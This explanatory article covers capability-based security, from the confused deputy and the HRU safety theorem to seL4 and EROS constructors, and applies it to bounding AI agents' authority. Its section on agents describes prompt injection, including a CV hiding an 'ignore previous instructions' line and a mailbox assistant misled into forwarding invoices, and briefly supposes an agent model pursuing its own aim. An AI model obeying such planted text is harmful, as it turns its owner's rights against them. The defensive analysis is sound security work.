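# Capability confinement and authority limits for software agents

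## What does it mean to bound what a program can ever reach?

In computer security, confinement means running a program so that it cannot pass information or rights to anyone its owner has not approved. One method is capability confinement, in which the program starts with a short list of things it may use and the underlying system gives it no other way to act. Butler Lampson posed the problem in 1973 with the example of a customer who wants to run a stranger's program on private data without the data leaking out. Operating-system designers have built kernels (the core programs of these systems) around the method, and researchers have proved theorems about some of those kernels. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to apply the same ideas to AI agents.

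Most computers do not limit a program to what it needs. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and key presses, and perhaps save its state to one file. On common operating systems it runs with every right of the person who started it, so it could search that person's email and use eBay to sell what it found, without breaking any rules. Miller and Shapiro blame the rules themselves rather than a bug in the usual sense, since each operating system does what its designers specified.

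### Subjects, objects and the access graph

A subject is anything that can act and hold rights, such as a program, a running process or an agent. An object is anything a subject may act on, such as a file, a printer or a network service. Subjects are objects too, since one program can send messages to another. A permission is a right to act on an object directly. The access graph records which permissions each subject holds over each object at one moment. It can be drawn as a set of dots, with an arrow from each subject to each object it may use.

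The base system enforces the rules on the programs it hosts. It may be a kernel, a processor, a language runtime or a gateway that every request must pass through. What counts as the base system depends on the level of analysis. For example, an operating system is the base for a web browser, and the browser is the base for the pages that run inside it.

A subject's authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through others that act for it, and is easy to confuse with its permissions. Miller and Shapiro explain the difference with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Unix systems list their user accounts, and to send messages to Bob. Bob has no permission to read the file, but Alice reads it and sends Bob a copy. The access graph still has no arrow from Bob to the file, yet Bob can read everything in it for as long as Alice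 keeps sending copies. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission, and would be missing from a list of subjects with permission to read it.

Bob's authority depends on both the permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and the behaviour of Alice's code, which forwards what it reads. If her code sent Bob only the number of accounts, he would have authority to learn only that number. The access graph alone therefore can't establish what Bob will learn, but it can sometimes rule out his learning anything from the file. If no chain of permitted messages connects the file to Bob, its contents can't reach him whatever the programs do, at least by open routes. (Covert channels, which send information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing, are a separate problem.) If a chain does exist, Bob might learn the contents, and ruling that out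 requires knowing what particular programs do.

Security engineers have long recommended "least privilege", the principle that a program should run with no more rights than its task requires. Miller and Shapiro write that it is unclear whether this means least permission or least authority, and that the two are enormously different.

### Capabilities and ambient authority

The idea of a capability comes from a March 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn on computers that run many people's computations at once. In their design, each computation runs inside a "sphere of protection" defined by a list of capabilities. Each entry in the list points to an object and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read a stretch of memory, read and write it, or execute it as a program. The computation uses an entry by giving its position in the list, and it has no way to refer to an object that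 has no entry.

A program that could write entries in its own list would defeat the scheme. The first machine to use the idea, a time-sharing system that MIT built on a PDP-1 computer, kept each process's list in a reserved part of the process's memory. According to the history *Early Capability Architectures*, programs could not read that part, and only the operating system could change it. A capability is therefore an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits its use.

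The 1966 design already included a small form of confinement. A process could create a subordinate process with an empty list, copy a few of its own capabilities into that list, and run an untested procedure there. A mistake in the procedure could damage only the objects whose capabilities the parent had copied.

Two Unix commands show how this differs from ordinary practice. Both copy the contents of one file into another:

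- `cp foo bar`
- `cat < foo > bar`

In the first, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes `cp` only two names, "foo" and "bar", and `cp` must ask the operating system to open the files they refer to. The user might have typed the name of any file the user can open, so Miller and Shapiro stress that `cp` has to run with all of the user's rights over files.

In the second command, the shell opens both files before `cat` begins. It then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbered handles to open files, one for reading and one for writing. `cat` never receives the file names. On a real Unix system `cat` also runs with all of the user's rights, as Miller and Shapiro concede, so the second command is no safer in practice. But `cat` needs only the two descriptors. If the operating system took away every other right, `cp` would stop working but `cat` would still work,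 and a malicious or faulty version of `cat` could do no worse than ruin `bar`.

Rights of the kind that `cp` depends on go by the name of ambient authority: a program has them because of who runs it, and can use them without presenting any reference. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority that a program exercises but does not select. They compare it to a world with doors and no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy. The Unix function `open()` behaves like such a door. A program calls it with a file name and offers no credential, and the call succeeds or fails according to the user account behind the program. ("Authority" has a looser sense in that phrase than in the case of Alice and Bob, since it refers mainly to rights of direct access.)

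### The confused deputy

Ambient authority does harm even when every program is honest. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Its engineers wanted statistics on which language features customers used, so they had the compiler write them to a file there, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

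Customers could also type the name of a file where the compiler should put optional debugging output. One customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and typed that. The compiler then requested that the operating system open the file for writing. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the compiler's code was written, and some people had legitimate access to it. Checking only for (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody else added the licence.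 The operating system's rule for deciding whether a program could open a file also kept growing, until it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of rights, the customer who ran it and its licence, with no way to specify which it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources, and the same difficulty arose with rights over things other than files. With capabilities, the compiler uses its own capability for the statistics file to write statistics, and a capability supplied by the customer to write debugging output. A customer who holds no capability for the billing file therefore cannot direct debugging output to it.

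A confused deputy is a program that is led into using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. For the customer, this is a form of privilege escalation, which means gaining or acting with rights beyond those granted. The compiler's own permissions did not change, since it could write to the billing file both before and after the accident. Miller and colleagues place the fault in the purpose for which the compiler used a right, which a list of rights does not record. They also warn that removing ambient authority makes a safe deputy possible but does not guarantee one. A program that collects many capabilities and tries each in turn until one works is as easy to mislead as Tymshare's compiler.

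### Why the number of actions drops out

The access graph describes access at one moment. Bounding what a program can *ever* reach also requires the rules by which the graph may change and a way to reason about every possible sequence of changes. The usual tool is an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves.

A toy system with one program shows how the argument runs. The base system keeps a set *G* of the rights that the program holds now, and a policy *P*, a fixed upper limit on the rights that may ever appear in *G*. Let *P* contain three rights: read notes, read diary and write draft. The program can do only three kinds of thing. It can use a right that it holds, which leaves *G* unchanged. It can give up a right, which makes *G* smaller. Or it can request a new right, which the base system adds to *G* if *P* contains it and otherwise refuses.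 Here is a run of three steps:

| Step | What the program does | Rights in *G* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing yet | read notes, write draft |
| 1 | requests "read diary", which is in *P* | read notes, read diary, write draft |
| 2 | requests "send mail", which is not in *P* | read notes, read diary, write draft |
| 3 | gives up "read notes" | read diary, write draft |

We can prove by induction that *G* never contains anything outside *P*. At the start, *G* is within *P* by inspection. Suppose it is still within *P* after *n* steps. In the next step, the program can only use, give up or request a right. If it uses a right, *G* stays the same. If it gives one up, *G* shrinks, so it remains within *P*. If it requests one, *G* either stays the same or gains something that *P* already contains. *G* is therefore within *P* after step *n* + 1, and so after every step.

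The proof never uses the value of *n*, so the invariant holds after any number of steps. The proof also makes no assumption about what the program is for, how capable it is or who wrote it. By contrast, the chance that a filter fails at least once grows with the number of bad requests. If a filter catches each bad request independently with probability 0.999, a program that makes 1,000 of them gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 bad requests, the probability exceeds 99 per cent.

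Many true statements are not invariants. "The program cannot read the diary" is true at the start of the toy run, and it would stay true for a million steps if the program only read notes and wrote drafts, but step 1 makes it false. Watching a system behave well for a long time therefore cannot show that a statement is an invariant. That requires checking every kind of step, which is harder in real systems than in the toy because subjects can also create new objects and hand rights to one another.

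The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the enforcing check. If a memory error let the program write directly into *G*, that write would be a fourth kind of step, and the proof would fail there. The second is that *P* stays fixed, which stops being true once an administrator edits it.

Even when both hold, the result covers only permissions. After step 1 the program may read the diary and write the draft, so it can copy the diary into the draft, and anyone who may read the draft can then read the diary's contents. This is the same situation as Bob's, and the invariant holds throughout. Whoever writes *P* has to consider such chains beforehand.

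### AI agents in these terms

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, describes an agent as something that relies on an AI model, such as a large language model, to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. For the purpose of bounding what it can reach, an agent has three parts. A language model proposes an action in text, such as "send this message to that address". Ordinary software reads the proposal and carries it out. The third part is the credentials, such as passwords, keys or access tokens, that the software uses to get other services to accept its requests.

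In the access graph, the subject that holds the rights is the running software, together with whatever its credentials unlock. The model does not appear in the graph, and its text selects among the actions open to that software. A proof like the one for the toy system can therefore treat the model's output as arbitrary, so it covers a model that makes mistakes, one that pursues its own aim, and one that a stranger has misled.

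The last of these is a practical worry because of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in an agent's input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model follows that line as a command, although the recruiter supplied the CV as data. The same thing can happen to an agent that reads web pages or email. NIST, the American standards institute, uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that plant malicious instructions in data an agent may take in.

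David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". It closely resembles Hardy's compiler, but a programmer could repair the compiler by giving it separate capabilities for separate purposes and writing code that never mixes them. A language model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. Judging from how present models work, David C sees a strong possibility that developers will never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection, an older, related attack in which someone slips database commands into a form field. Some defences make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but for an agent that can call tools, he advises developers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

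That worst case concerns authority, so it depends on how the agent's rights combine. Suppose an assistant may read its owner's mailbox and send mail, and a stranger's message persuades the model to forward last month's invoices. The assistant gains no new rights, and the access graph does not change. A policy that withheld "send mail", or allowed it only to addresses the owner had chosen, would have prevented this even though the model was fooled.

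### Open systems and the central question

So far, one base system has enforced the rules on every program. Agents often work in open systems, most clearly the internet, whose parts belong to parties who do not trust one another and who may join or leave at any time. Miller and Shapiro compare a pocket calculator that comes in a box with a calculation service on its maker's website. At least before wireless, a buyer could see that no wires came out of the boxed calculator and conclude that her financial figures would stay inside. If she types the same figures into the website, she has no such evidence, because the service runs on the maker's machine and may already have connections to anyone, none of which appear in an access graph she can inspect.

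Suppose a company's purchasing agent may read a catalogue, send messages to suppliers and spend up to £500 from one account. These rights are entries in the company's access graph, and an invariant can limit them permanently. The agent can also cause effects that the graph does not represent. A message may lead a supplier's employee to ship goods or cancel another customer's order, and the graph contains no arrow for either. The agent could also gain rights from outside the system that enforces the limit. If a supplier replied with a password for its own ordering site, nothing would change in the company's base system, since the agent could already send messages to that site, but the supplier's computers would now accept orders that they would previously have rejected.

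A correct proof about the rights an agent holds may not cover the effects the agent causes or the rights it acquires elsewhere. The central question is whether limits on an agent's authority, credentials and resources give a guarantee that holds however many actions the agent takes, given that any limit on physical effects depends on a model of the physical world.

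## Can it be decided in advance whether a program will ever gain a right?

The toy system checked each request against a fixed policy, so anyone could find the limit by reading a list. Many real systems have no such list, so whether a program could ever gain a particular right depends on the initial rights and the rules for changing them.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, called this question the safety problem and proved that no algorithm can solve it for every set of rules. For some sets of rules, a short calculation on the access graph is enough to decide it. seL4, a small kernel based on capabilities, uses rules of this kind.

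### The access matrix

Harrison and colleagues write the access graph as a table, the access matrix. Each subject has a row, each object has a column, and each cell lists the rights that the subject holds over the object. Subjects have columns too, because one subject can hold rights over another. Six primitive operations can change the matrix:

- enter a right into a cell
- delete a right from a cell
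- create a subject
- create an object
- destroy a subject
- destroy an object

Programs change the matrix only through commands, which the system's designer defines in advance. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they all do, it carries out a fixed list of primitive operations; otherwise it does nothing. Commands contain no loops or branches, and they can test for the presence of a right but not for its absence.

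One example in the 1976 paper has commands for sharing files. "Create" makes a file and gives its creator the right "own" over it. "Confer" lets an owner give any subject the right to read, write or execute the file, and "remove" lets the owner take such a right back. Suppose that Sam and Joe are two processes with no rights at all. Sam creates the files Code and Data, then confers on Joe the right to execute Code and the right to read Data. The matrix now looks like this:

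| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | none | none | own | own |
| Joe | none | none | execute | read |

Harrison and colleagues say a command "leaks" a right when it enters the right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. A leak need not be harmful, since Sam leaked two rights to Joe on purpose. To find out whether Joe could spread a right further, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting the subjects the owner trusts from the matrix and testing what the rest could do. With Sam deleted, nobody owns Data, so Joe cannot give anyone else the right to read it.

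### Why no algorithm works for every set of rules

The proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states, a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which specifies the symbol to write, the next state and whether to move left or right. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

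Harrison and colleagues show how to build a protection system that imitates any given Turing machine. Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which records the order of the cells. Symbols and states become rights. Each subject holds a right over itself that stands for its cell's symbol, and the subject for the cell under the head also holds the right for the machine's current state. The last subject holds a special right, "end".

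Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, with the head on the second cell and the machine in state *q*. The machine's table specifies that in state *q*, on reading X, it writes Y, enters state *p* and moves left. The matching command takes two subjects. It tests whether the first owns the second, and whether the second holds *q* and X over itself. If so, it deletes *q* and X from the second subject's cell, enters Y there, and enters *p* for the first subject:

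| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, *p* |
| 2 | X, *q* | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z, end | Z, end |

When the head moves right past the last subject, another command creates a new subject for the next cell. At most one command can run at any time, because the machine never has more than one possible move. The matrix therefore follows the machine's computation exactly, and the right representing the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system would also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

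Safety can be undecidable even when the set of commands is fixed. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program, so if the commands imitate one, no algorithm can decide the safety of every starting matrix. The proof depends on creating subjects without limit. A system with no create commands has only finitely many possible matrices, so safety is decidable, but deciding it in general probably takes exponential time.

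Harrison and colleagues found that safety is also decidable for "mono-operational" systems, where each command performs a single primitive operation. These systems are too limited for most purposes, though, since even the file-sharing example needs a command that both creates a file and records its owner.

### Two corrections to the 1976 paper

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, reported two errors in the paper. One is in the proof about mono-operational systems. To bound the number of steps a leak could need, Harrison and colleagues assumed that an analyst can ignore commands that delete rights or destroy objects.

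Tripunitara and Li give a counterexample with one subject that holds a right *r* over itself, and two commands, one to enter *r* and one to delete it. Entering *r* at the start is not a leak, because the cell already contains it. Entering it is a leak only after *r* has been deleted. They repaired the proof to account for such deletions, and safety remains decidable for these systems.

They also question a definition that counts this as unsafe, since the subject ends with exactly the rights it started with. They prefer to call a system unsafe only if a right can appear in a cell that did not initially contain it, and they think Harrison and colleagues most likely meant this.

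The other error is in Harrison and colleagues' method for turning a question about rights over one object, such as Sam's file Data, into the general question of whether a right can leak anywhere. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in this method. For example, it marks the object with a special right, but the mark disappears if one command destroys the object and another recreates it.

A correct conversion in that direction would not have settled whether the question about one object is decidable, so Tripunitara and Li supplied a conversion in the opposite direction. One can answer the general question by asking the narrower one about each existing object and then about one object that does not exist yet. An algorithm for the narrower question would solve the general one, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. The main theorem holds under both definitions of safety, with one small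 repair for machines that start in their final state.

### What the theorem leaves open

Miller and Shapiro write that the 1976 theorem shows it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules with an undecidable safety problem. They say people often misread it as showing that safety is never decidable. Harrison and colleagues had themselves warned against this misreading, comparing their result with one about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers can still prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous. They added that people who verify operating systems would have to work on restricted or individual cases.

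The theorem also applies only to algorithms that always give the exact answer. Miller and Shapiro point out that a conservative test can answer with a reliable "no" or a "maybe". A test that always answered "maybe" would never be wrong but would be useless. The practical aim is to find rules for which a quick test answers "no" in most cases where "no" is correct.

### The take-grant model

Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder proposed such a set of rules in 1977. It became the classical access model for capability systems, according to Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone (2008), in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*. Two rights have special roles, "take" and "grant". In the table below, S, X and Y are nodes in the access graph:

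| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take | S holds "take" over X, and X holds rights over Y | S gains some or all of X's rights over Y |
| Grant | S holds "grant" over X, and S holds rights over Y | X gains some or all of S's rights over Y |
| Create | none | a new node appears, and S holds rights over it |
| Remove | S holds rights over X | S loses some or all of those rights |

Cooperating programs can use a grant link to pass rights in either direction. Suppose Ann holds "grant" over Ben, and Ben can read a file that Ann cannot. Ann creates a new node, the box, and holds both "take" and "grant" over it. She grants Ben the "grant" right over the box. Ben uses it to give the box his right to read the file, and Ann then takes that right from the box. Similar steps let programs pass rights in either direction along a take link.

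The direction of the links therefore does not matter, at least in a graph where every node can act. Ann can eventually gain the right to read the file if and only if some node already holds that right and a chain of take and grant links connects that node to Ann. Checking this takes one search of the graph, and Lipton and Snyder proved that the time needed grows only in proportion to the graph's size.

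This does not contradict the undecidability theorem, because the take-grant rules are much weaker than arbitrary commands. Harrison and colleagues simulate a Turing machine with commands that test for one combination of rights and then enter a different right. Taking and granting only copy existing rights.

### The version for seL4

Elkaduwe and colleagues adapted the model to seL4 and proved their results in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their model has four rights: Read, Write, Grant and Create. It drops "take", so a capability moves only when a sender that holds Grant over the receiver passes on a copy. The sender can narrow the copy's rights (attenuation) but cannot widen them.

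In the classical model, any subject can create new nodes freely, but in seL4, creating an object requires a capability that has the Create right and represents a region of unused memory. A seL4 program can use only the memory its capabilities cover, so limiting its capabilities also limits its memory.

The proof sorts the nodes into groups. It links two nodes if either holds Grant over the other, and puts two nodes in the same group if a chain of links connects them. A node with no links to others forms a group by itself. The relation of being in the same group is the symmetric, reflexive and transitive closure of the grant links.

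Ignoring direction is reasonable even without "take". If a node holds Grant over both itself and a neighbour, it can send the neighbour a copy of its Grant capability over itself. The neighbour can then grant rights back.

From this grouping, Elkaduwe and colleagues prove two theorems. If two existing nodes are in different groups, no sequence of operations will ever let one pass capabilities to the other. If no member of a group holds a particular right over an existing object, no member will ever gain it, even if the group creates new members. Both theorems assume that no capability points to an object that does not exist yet, and that new objects never overlap old ones in memory. The model's operations preserve both conditions.

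The grouping can overestimate what programs will gain, such as when no node in a group holds Grant over itself. Elkaduwe and colleagues consider such systems rare and easy to analyse separately. Their proof took about 2,000 lines and was about an abstract model of seL4. At that stage they had only sketched how to connect it to the kernel's code.

### Only connectivity begets connectivity

Object-capability systems, in which programs can affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold, follow a similar principle. There are four ways for a program to come to hold a reference:

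- **Initial conditions:** Alice already holds a reference to Bob when the analysis begins.
- **Parenthood:** Alice creates Bob and receives the only reference to him.
- **Endowment:** Alice creates Bob and gives him some of her own references as she does so.
- **Introduction:** Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

Apart from the initial conditions, every way of gaining a reference depends on a reference that some program already holds or on creating something new. Miller and Shapiro summarise the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no reference connects two parts of the graph, no program can introduce a program in one part to a program in the other, so the parts stay separate forever.

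In Miller and Shapiro's model, any message can carry references, so every reference works like a grant link. Grants in seL4 correspond to introductions in that model, but seL4 also lets a program hold Write without Grant, so two groups can exchange data without exchanging capabilities.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) applies similar methods to AI agents. It represents delegation among users and agents as an authorization graph, uses mathematics from graph transformation, and includes preservation and soundness proofs.

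### An example with six nodes

Consider an office assistant under the seL4 rules. The system has an agent, a mail reader, a file store, a backup service, a payroll service and a log. They start with these capabilities:

| Holder | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Agent | Grant and Create over itself; Grant over the mail reader; Write to the log |
| Mail reader | Read on the file store |
| Backup service | Grant over itself; Read and Grant over the payroll service; Read and Write on the file store |
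| Payroll service | Write to the log |
| File store | none |
| Log | none |

Only two grant links connect different nodes. One connects the agent to the mail reader, and the other connects the backup service to the payroll service. The groups are therefore {agent, mail reader}, {backup service, payroll service}, {file store} and {log}.

To show that these groups never merge, we check each kind of operation:

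- **Reading and writing** change data but move no capabilities, so the links stay the same.
- **Removing and revoking** delete capabilities. This can split a group but cannot merge two.
- **Granting** requires the sender to hold Grant over the receiver, so both are already in the same group. The operation can add a new grant link only if the copied capability itself carries Grant over some third node. In that case, the sender already had links to both the receiver and the third node, so all three were in one group.
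- **Creating** requires the Create right, which only the agent holds at the start. Suppose the agent creates a helper. The helper starts with no capabilities, and the only capability to it goes to a node over which the agent holds Grant. The helper therefore joins the agent's group and has no link to any other.

The proof then works by induction, as in the toy system. No single operation merges two groups, so no sequence of operations does. Granting only copies rights the group already has, so the group's combined rights over the original six nodes never grow.

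The agent and the mail reader together hold Write on the log, Read on the file store and no rights over the payroll service. The agent might therefore gain Read on the file store, but it will never gain Write on it or any right over the payroll service. Gaining Read takes two steps:

1. The agent sends the mail reader a copy of its Grant capability over itself.
2. The mail reader uses this to send the agent its Read capability for the file store.

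### From rights to effects

These limits cover the agent's permissions, but its authority needs a separate check. The backup service can read payroll records and write them to the file store, where the mail reader can read them. Once the agent gains Read on the file store, it can read them too, so it can learn payroll data without ever gaining a right over the payroll service.

We can find such routes by searching the graph for chains of reading, writing and granting. In the other direction, the search shows that the agent cannot influence payroll by any open route. The agent and the mail reader can write only to the log and to objects they create. Nobody holds Read on the log, so nobody will ever gain it, and the backup and payroll services will never gain rights over the new objects.

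### Adding one link

Suppose the backup service needs to hand restored attachments to the mail reader, and an administrator gives it Grant over the mail reader. None of the six nodes could have done this, because no node in one group holds Grant over a node in another. If the administrator used a program that permanently held Grant over both, that program would be a seventh node, and all the nodes it could grant to would already form one group. Elkaduwe and colleagues avoid this by having their setup program hand out the initial capabilities, delete its own capabilities to the new nodes and exit.

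The new link merges {agent, mail reader} with {backup service, payroll service}. Any of the four might now gain rights that any other holds:

| Object | Agent and mail reader before | Merged group after |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Write | Write |
| File store | Read | Read, Write |
| Payroll service | none | Read, Grant |
| Backup service | none | Grant |

The agent can gain Read on the payroll service in three steps. The agent sends the mail reader a Grant capability over itself, as before. The backup service sends the mail reader its Read capability for the payroll service, and the mail reader passes that Read capability to the agent. The new capability was meant only for returning attachments, but the graph does not record that purpose.

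These steps also need the backup service and the mail reader to cooperate. If the backup service's code never passes on its payroll capability, the agent will not receive it, but a calculation from the access graph alone still gives "maybe". Miller explains in *Robust Composition* (2006) that such calculations treat every program as hostile. This makes a "no" reliable even if all the programs work together against the owner, but the calculations ignore any program written to restrict what others can do.

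## How can small trusted programs limit authority more tightly than permissions alone?

In the office example, once the backup service held Grant over the mail reader, the access graph alone showed only that the agent might gain Read on the payroll service. An analyst who reads the backup service's code and finds that it only ever sends restored attachments can conclude that the agent will not gain Read, although the graph is unchanged. The agent can still learn payroll data through the file store.

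Miller and Shapiro call a limit computed from the graph alone an arrangement-only bound. A tighter limit that also uses the known code of some of the programs is a partially behavioural bound. They advise using the first for possible adversaries and the second for the few programs whose behaviour one has reason to trust. Some of these trusted programs are only a few lines long, but if their code contains a mistake, only the arrangement-only bound still holds.

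### The revocable forwarder

Alice wants to let Bob use Carol for a while. If she sends Bob a reference to Carol, he can keep it forever, since nobody but Bob can remove a capability that he holds. In 1974 David Redell described a way round this, now known as the caretaker, and Miller and Shapiro give a simplified version. In outline:

```
function makeCaretaker(target):
    forwarder = object that, on any message m:
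        if target is empty: fail
        otherwise: send m to target and return the answer
    revoker = object that, on "revoke":
        target := empty
    return forwarder, revoker
```

Alice calls `makeCaretaker(Carol)`, sends Bob the forwarder and keeps the revoker. Bob uses the forwarder as if it were Carol, and the code works for any message that Carol accepts. When Alice calls "revoke", the variable that the forwarder and revoker share becomes empty and Bob's messages fail. If Bob has passed his access on to a fourth program, Ted, Ted loses it too, as Miller and colleagues point out, because Bob had only the forwarder to give. With one more line, the same code can let through only "read" messages.

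The access graph shows none of this. Bob has permission to use the forwarder before and after the revocation, and he never had permission to use Carol. Miller and Shapiro think this explains why several researchers declared revocation infeasible in capability systems: they looked only at permissions, and Alice had withdrawn Bob's authority over Carol without withdrawing any permission. A 1984 proposal by Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert to give security officers a list of everyone who has access to a compromised object has the same problem. Bob would be missing from Carol's list, even while he was using her, because Alice gave him access only to the forwarder.

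### The membrane

Bob can get past the caretaker if Carol helps him, even by accident. The forwarder returns whatever Carol answers, so if she answers a message with a reference to herself, Bob can reach her directly. Similarly, if Carol is a folder and Bob asks her for a file, he receives a direct reference to the file, which keeps working after Alice revokes his access to the folder.

A membrane deals with this by putting a forwarder around every reference that crosses it, in either direction. Miller credits the example in his thesis to Marc Stiegler. The idea fits in a few lines:

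```
function makeMembrane(target):
    open := true
    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return object that, on message m with arguments a, b, ...:
            if not open: fail
            answer = send m to x with wrap(a), wrap(b), ...
            return wrap(answer)
    revoker = object that, on "revoke":
        open := false
    return wrap(target), revoker
```

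Bob starts with a wrapped folder. When he asks it for a file, he gets a wrapped file, and if he asks that file for its parent folder, he gets another wrapper around the folder. All the wrappers share the variable `open`, so a single "revoke" disables them all.

The arguments need wrapping as well. Suppose Bob sends the folder a reference to his notebook and asks it to put a file there. If the folder received the notebook itself, it would send the file straight to the notebook, and Bob would have an unwrapped reference to the file. With the code above, the folder receives a wrapped notebook, and that wrapper wraps the file before passing it to Bob's notebook.

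As a result, neither side ever holds a direct reference to anything on the other side. This invariant holds at the start if the wrapped folder is the only connection between the two sides, and it continues to hold because every message across the membrane carries only data and wrapped references. *Capability confinement by membranes* (Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy, 2005) requires the two groups to be separate at the start, and the second to have no direct access to the first. The membrane can't take back data, so Bob keeps any text he has already read.

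Jaradin and colleagues also describe a different construct called a membrane, designed as an extension to a subset of the programming language Oz. Each instruction runs inside a membrane that has a set of references, and it can use a reference only if that reference is both in scope and in the set. A new membrane starts cut off from everything outside it, and only the "export" operation can add outside references, so a proof of confinement can concentrate on the uses of that operation. One drawback is that a program may again be able to name something it cannot use, which brings back confused deputies. An attacker might also defeat revocation by trapping a revoker inside a membrane where it no longer works. They therefore recommend the construct only as a fallback for careful design. They expect the wrapping kind of membrane to avoid confused deputies, since a wrapper and the original are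 different references.

### Sealing

Sometimes Alice wants Bob to carry something that he must not use. For this she needs a pair of functions, one that seals a value in a box and one that opens such boxes. The technique goes back to a 1973 paper by James Morris. Morris starts from procedures that a user can run but cannot look inside, and the code below depends on exactly that property:

```
function makeSealPair():
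    slot := empty
    function seal(value):
        return object that, on "open":
            slot := value
    function unseal(box):
        slot := empty
        send "open" to box
        value = slot
        slot := empty
        if value is empty: fail
        return value
    return seal, unseal
```

Alice seals a reference to Carol and gives the box to Bob, who takes it to Dave, the only holder of `unseal`. Bob can send "open" to the box, but this only puts the reference into a variable that he can't read. When Dave calls `unseal`, the function clears the variable, opens the box and reads what the box put there. If Bob swaps in a fake box, it can't access the variable, so the variable stays empty and the call fails. Bob could still deliver an older genuine box in place of the new one. The code also assumes that calls don't overlap, since two calls at once could mix up their contents.

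Judging from the graph alone, Bob might gain access to Carol, because he holds the box and the box holds Carol, but the code prevents this. Dave needs both the box and `unseal` to gain access to Carol.

Sealing can also show who made something. If only one program can seal, anyone who manages to open a box learns that its contents came through that program. Miller and Shapiro use a similar mechanism, which they call a trademark, to let a customer check that a piece of software comes in packaging she trusts.

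### The EROS constructor

Caretakers, membranes and seals control the references that Alice hands out, but not the connections a program had before she started using it. Those connections are the difficulty with running a stranger's program on private data, so the operating system has to control how the program is created. KeyKOS did this with "factories", and EROS, a redesign of KeyKOS that Jonathan Shapiro worked on, does it with "constructors".

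Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, goes through the procedure in a message to a mailing list. A developer who has written a program builds a constructor for it, and users then ask the constructor for running copies:

1. The developer's tools ask the metaconstructor, a trusted system service, for a new, empty constructor.
2. They install the capabilities that every copy of the program should start with.
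3. They seal the constructor, after which nobody can add more.
4. Before running the program, a user asks the constructor whether a new copy would have any capability to the outside world apart from those the user supplies.
5. If the answer is "no", the user provides memory and processor time, and the constructor creates the copy.

In Shapiro's example, a user has a phone book program and does not want its developer to see the contents. The user controls some of the program's initial capabilities, so the contents could reach the developer only through the capabilities that the developer installed.

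The constructor is trusted code, and it answers by a mechanical test. In a second message from October 2005, Shapiro says that it counts an initial capability as safe in three cases:

- The kernel itself implements the capability, and it is one of a few that are safe by definition.
- The capability is both read-only and "weak".
- The capability leads to another sealed constructor, whose own products pass these tests.

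Read-only access is not enough to confine a program, because a read-only capability may lead to an object that stores other capabilities, and one of those may allow writing. The program could fetch that capability and use it to send data out. A weak capability prevents this by downgrading every capability fetched through it. Fetched capabilities become weak and read-only, except that a capability for sending messages to another process becomes a void capability, which does nothing. Everything reachable from a weak, read-only capability is therefore read-only too. Shapiro adds that the system can enforce this only for objects that the kernel implements. If an ordinary process implemented the object, the meaning of "read-only" would depend on that process's code.

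Suppose the developer of the phone book installs these capabilities:

| Initial capability | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Weak, read-only access to a stored list of area codes | safe |
| The constructor of a sorting program that is itself confined | safe |
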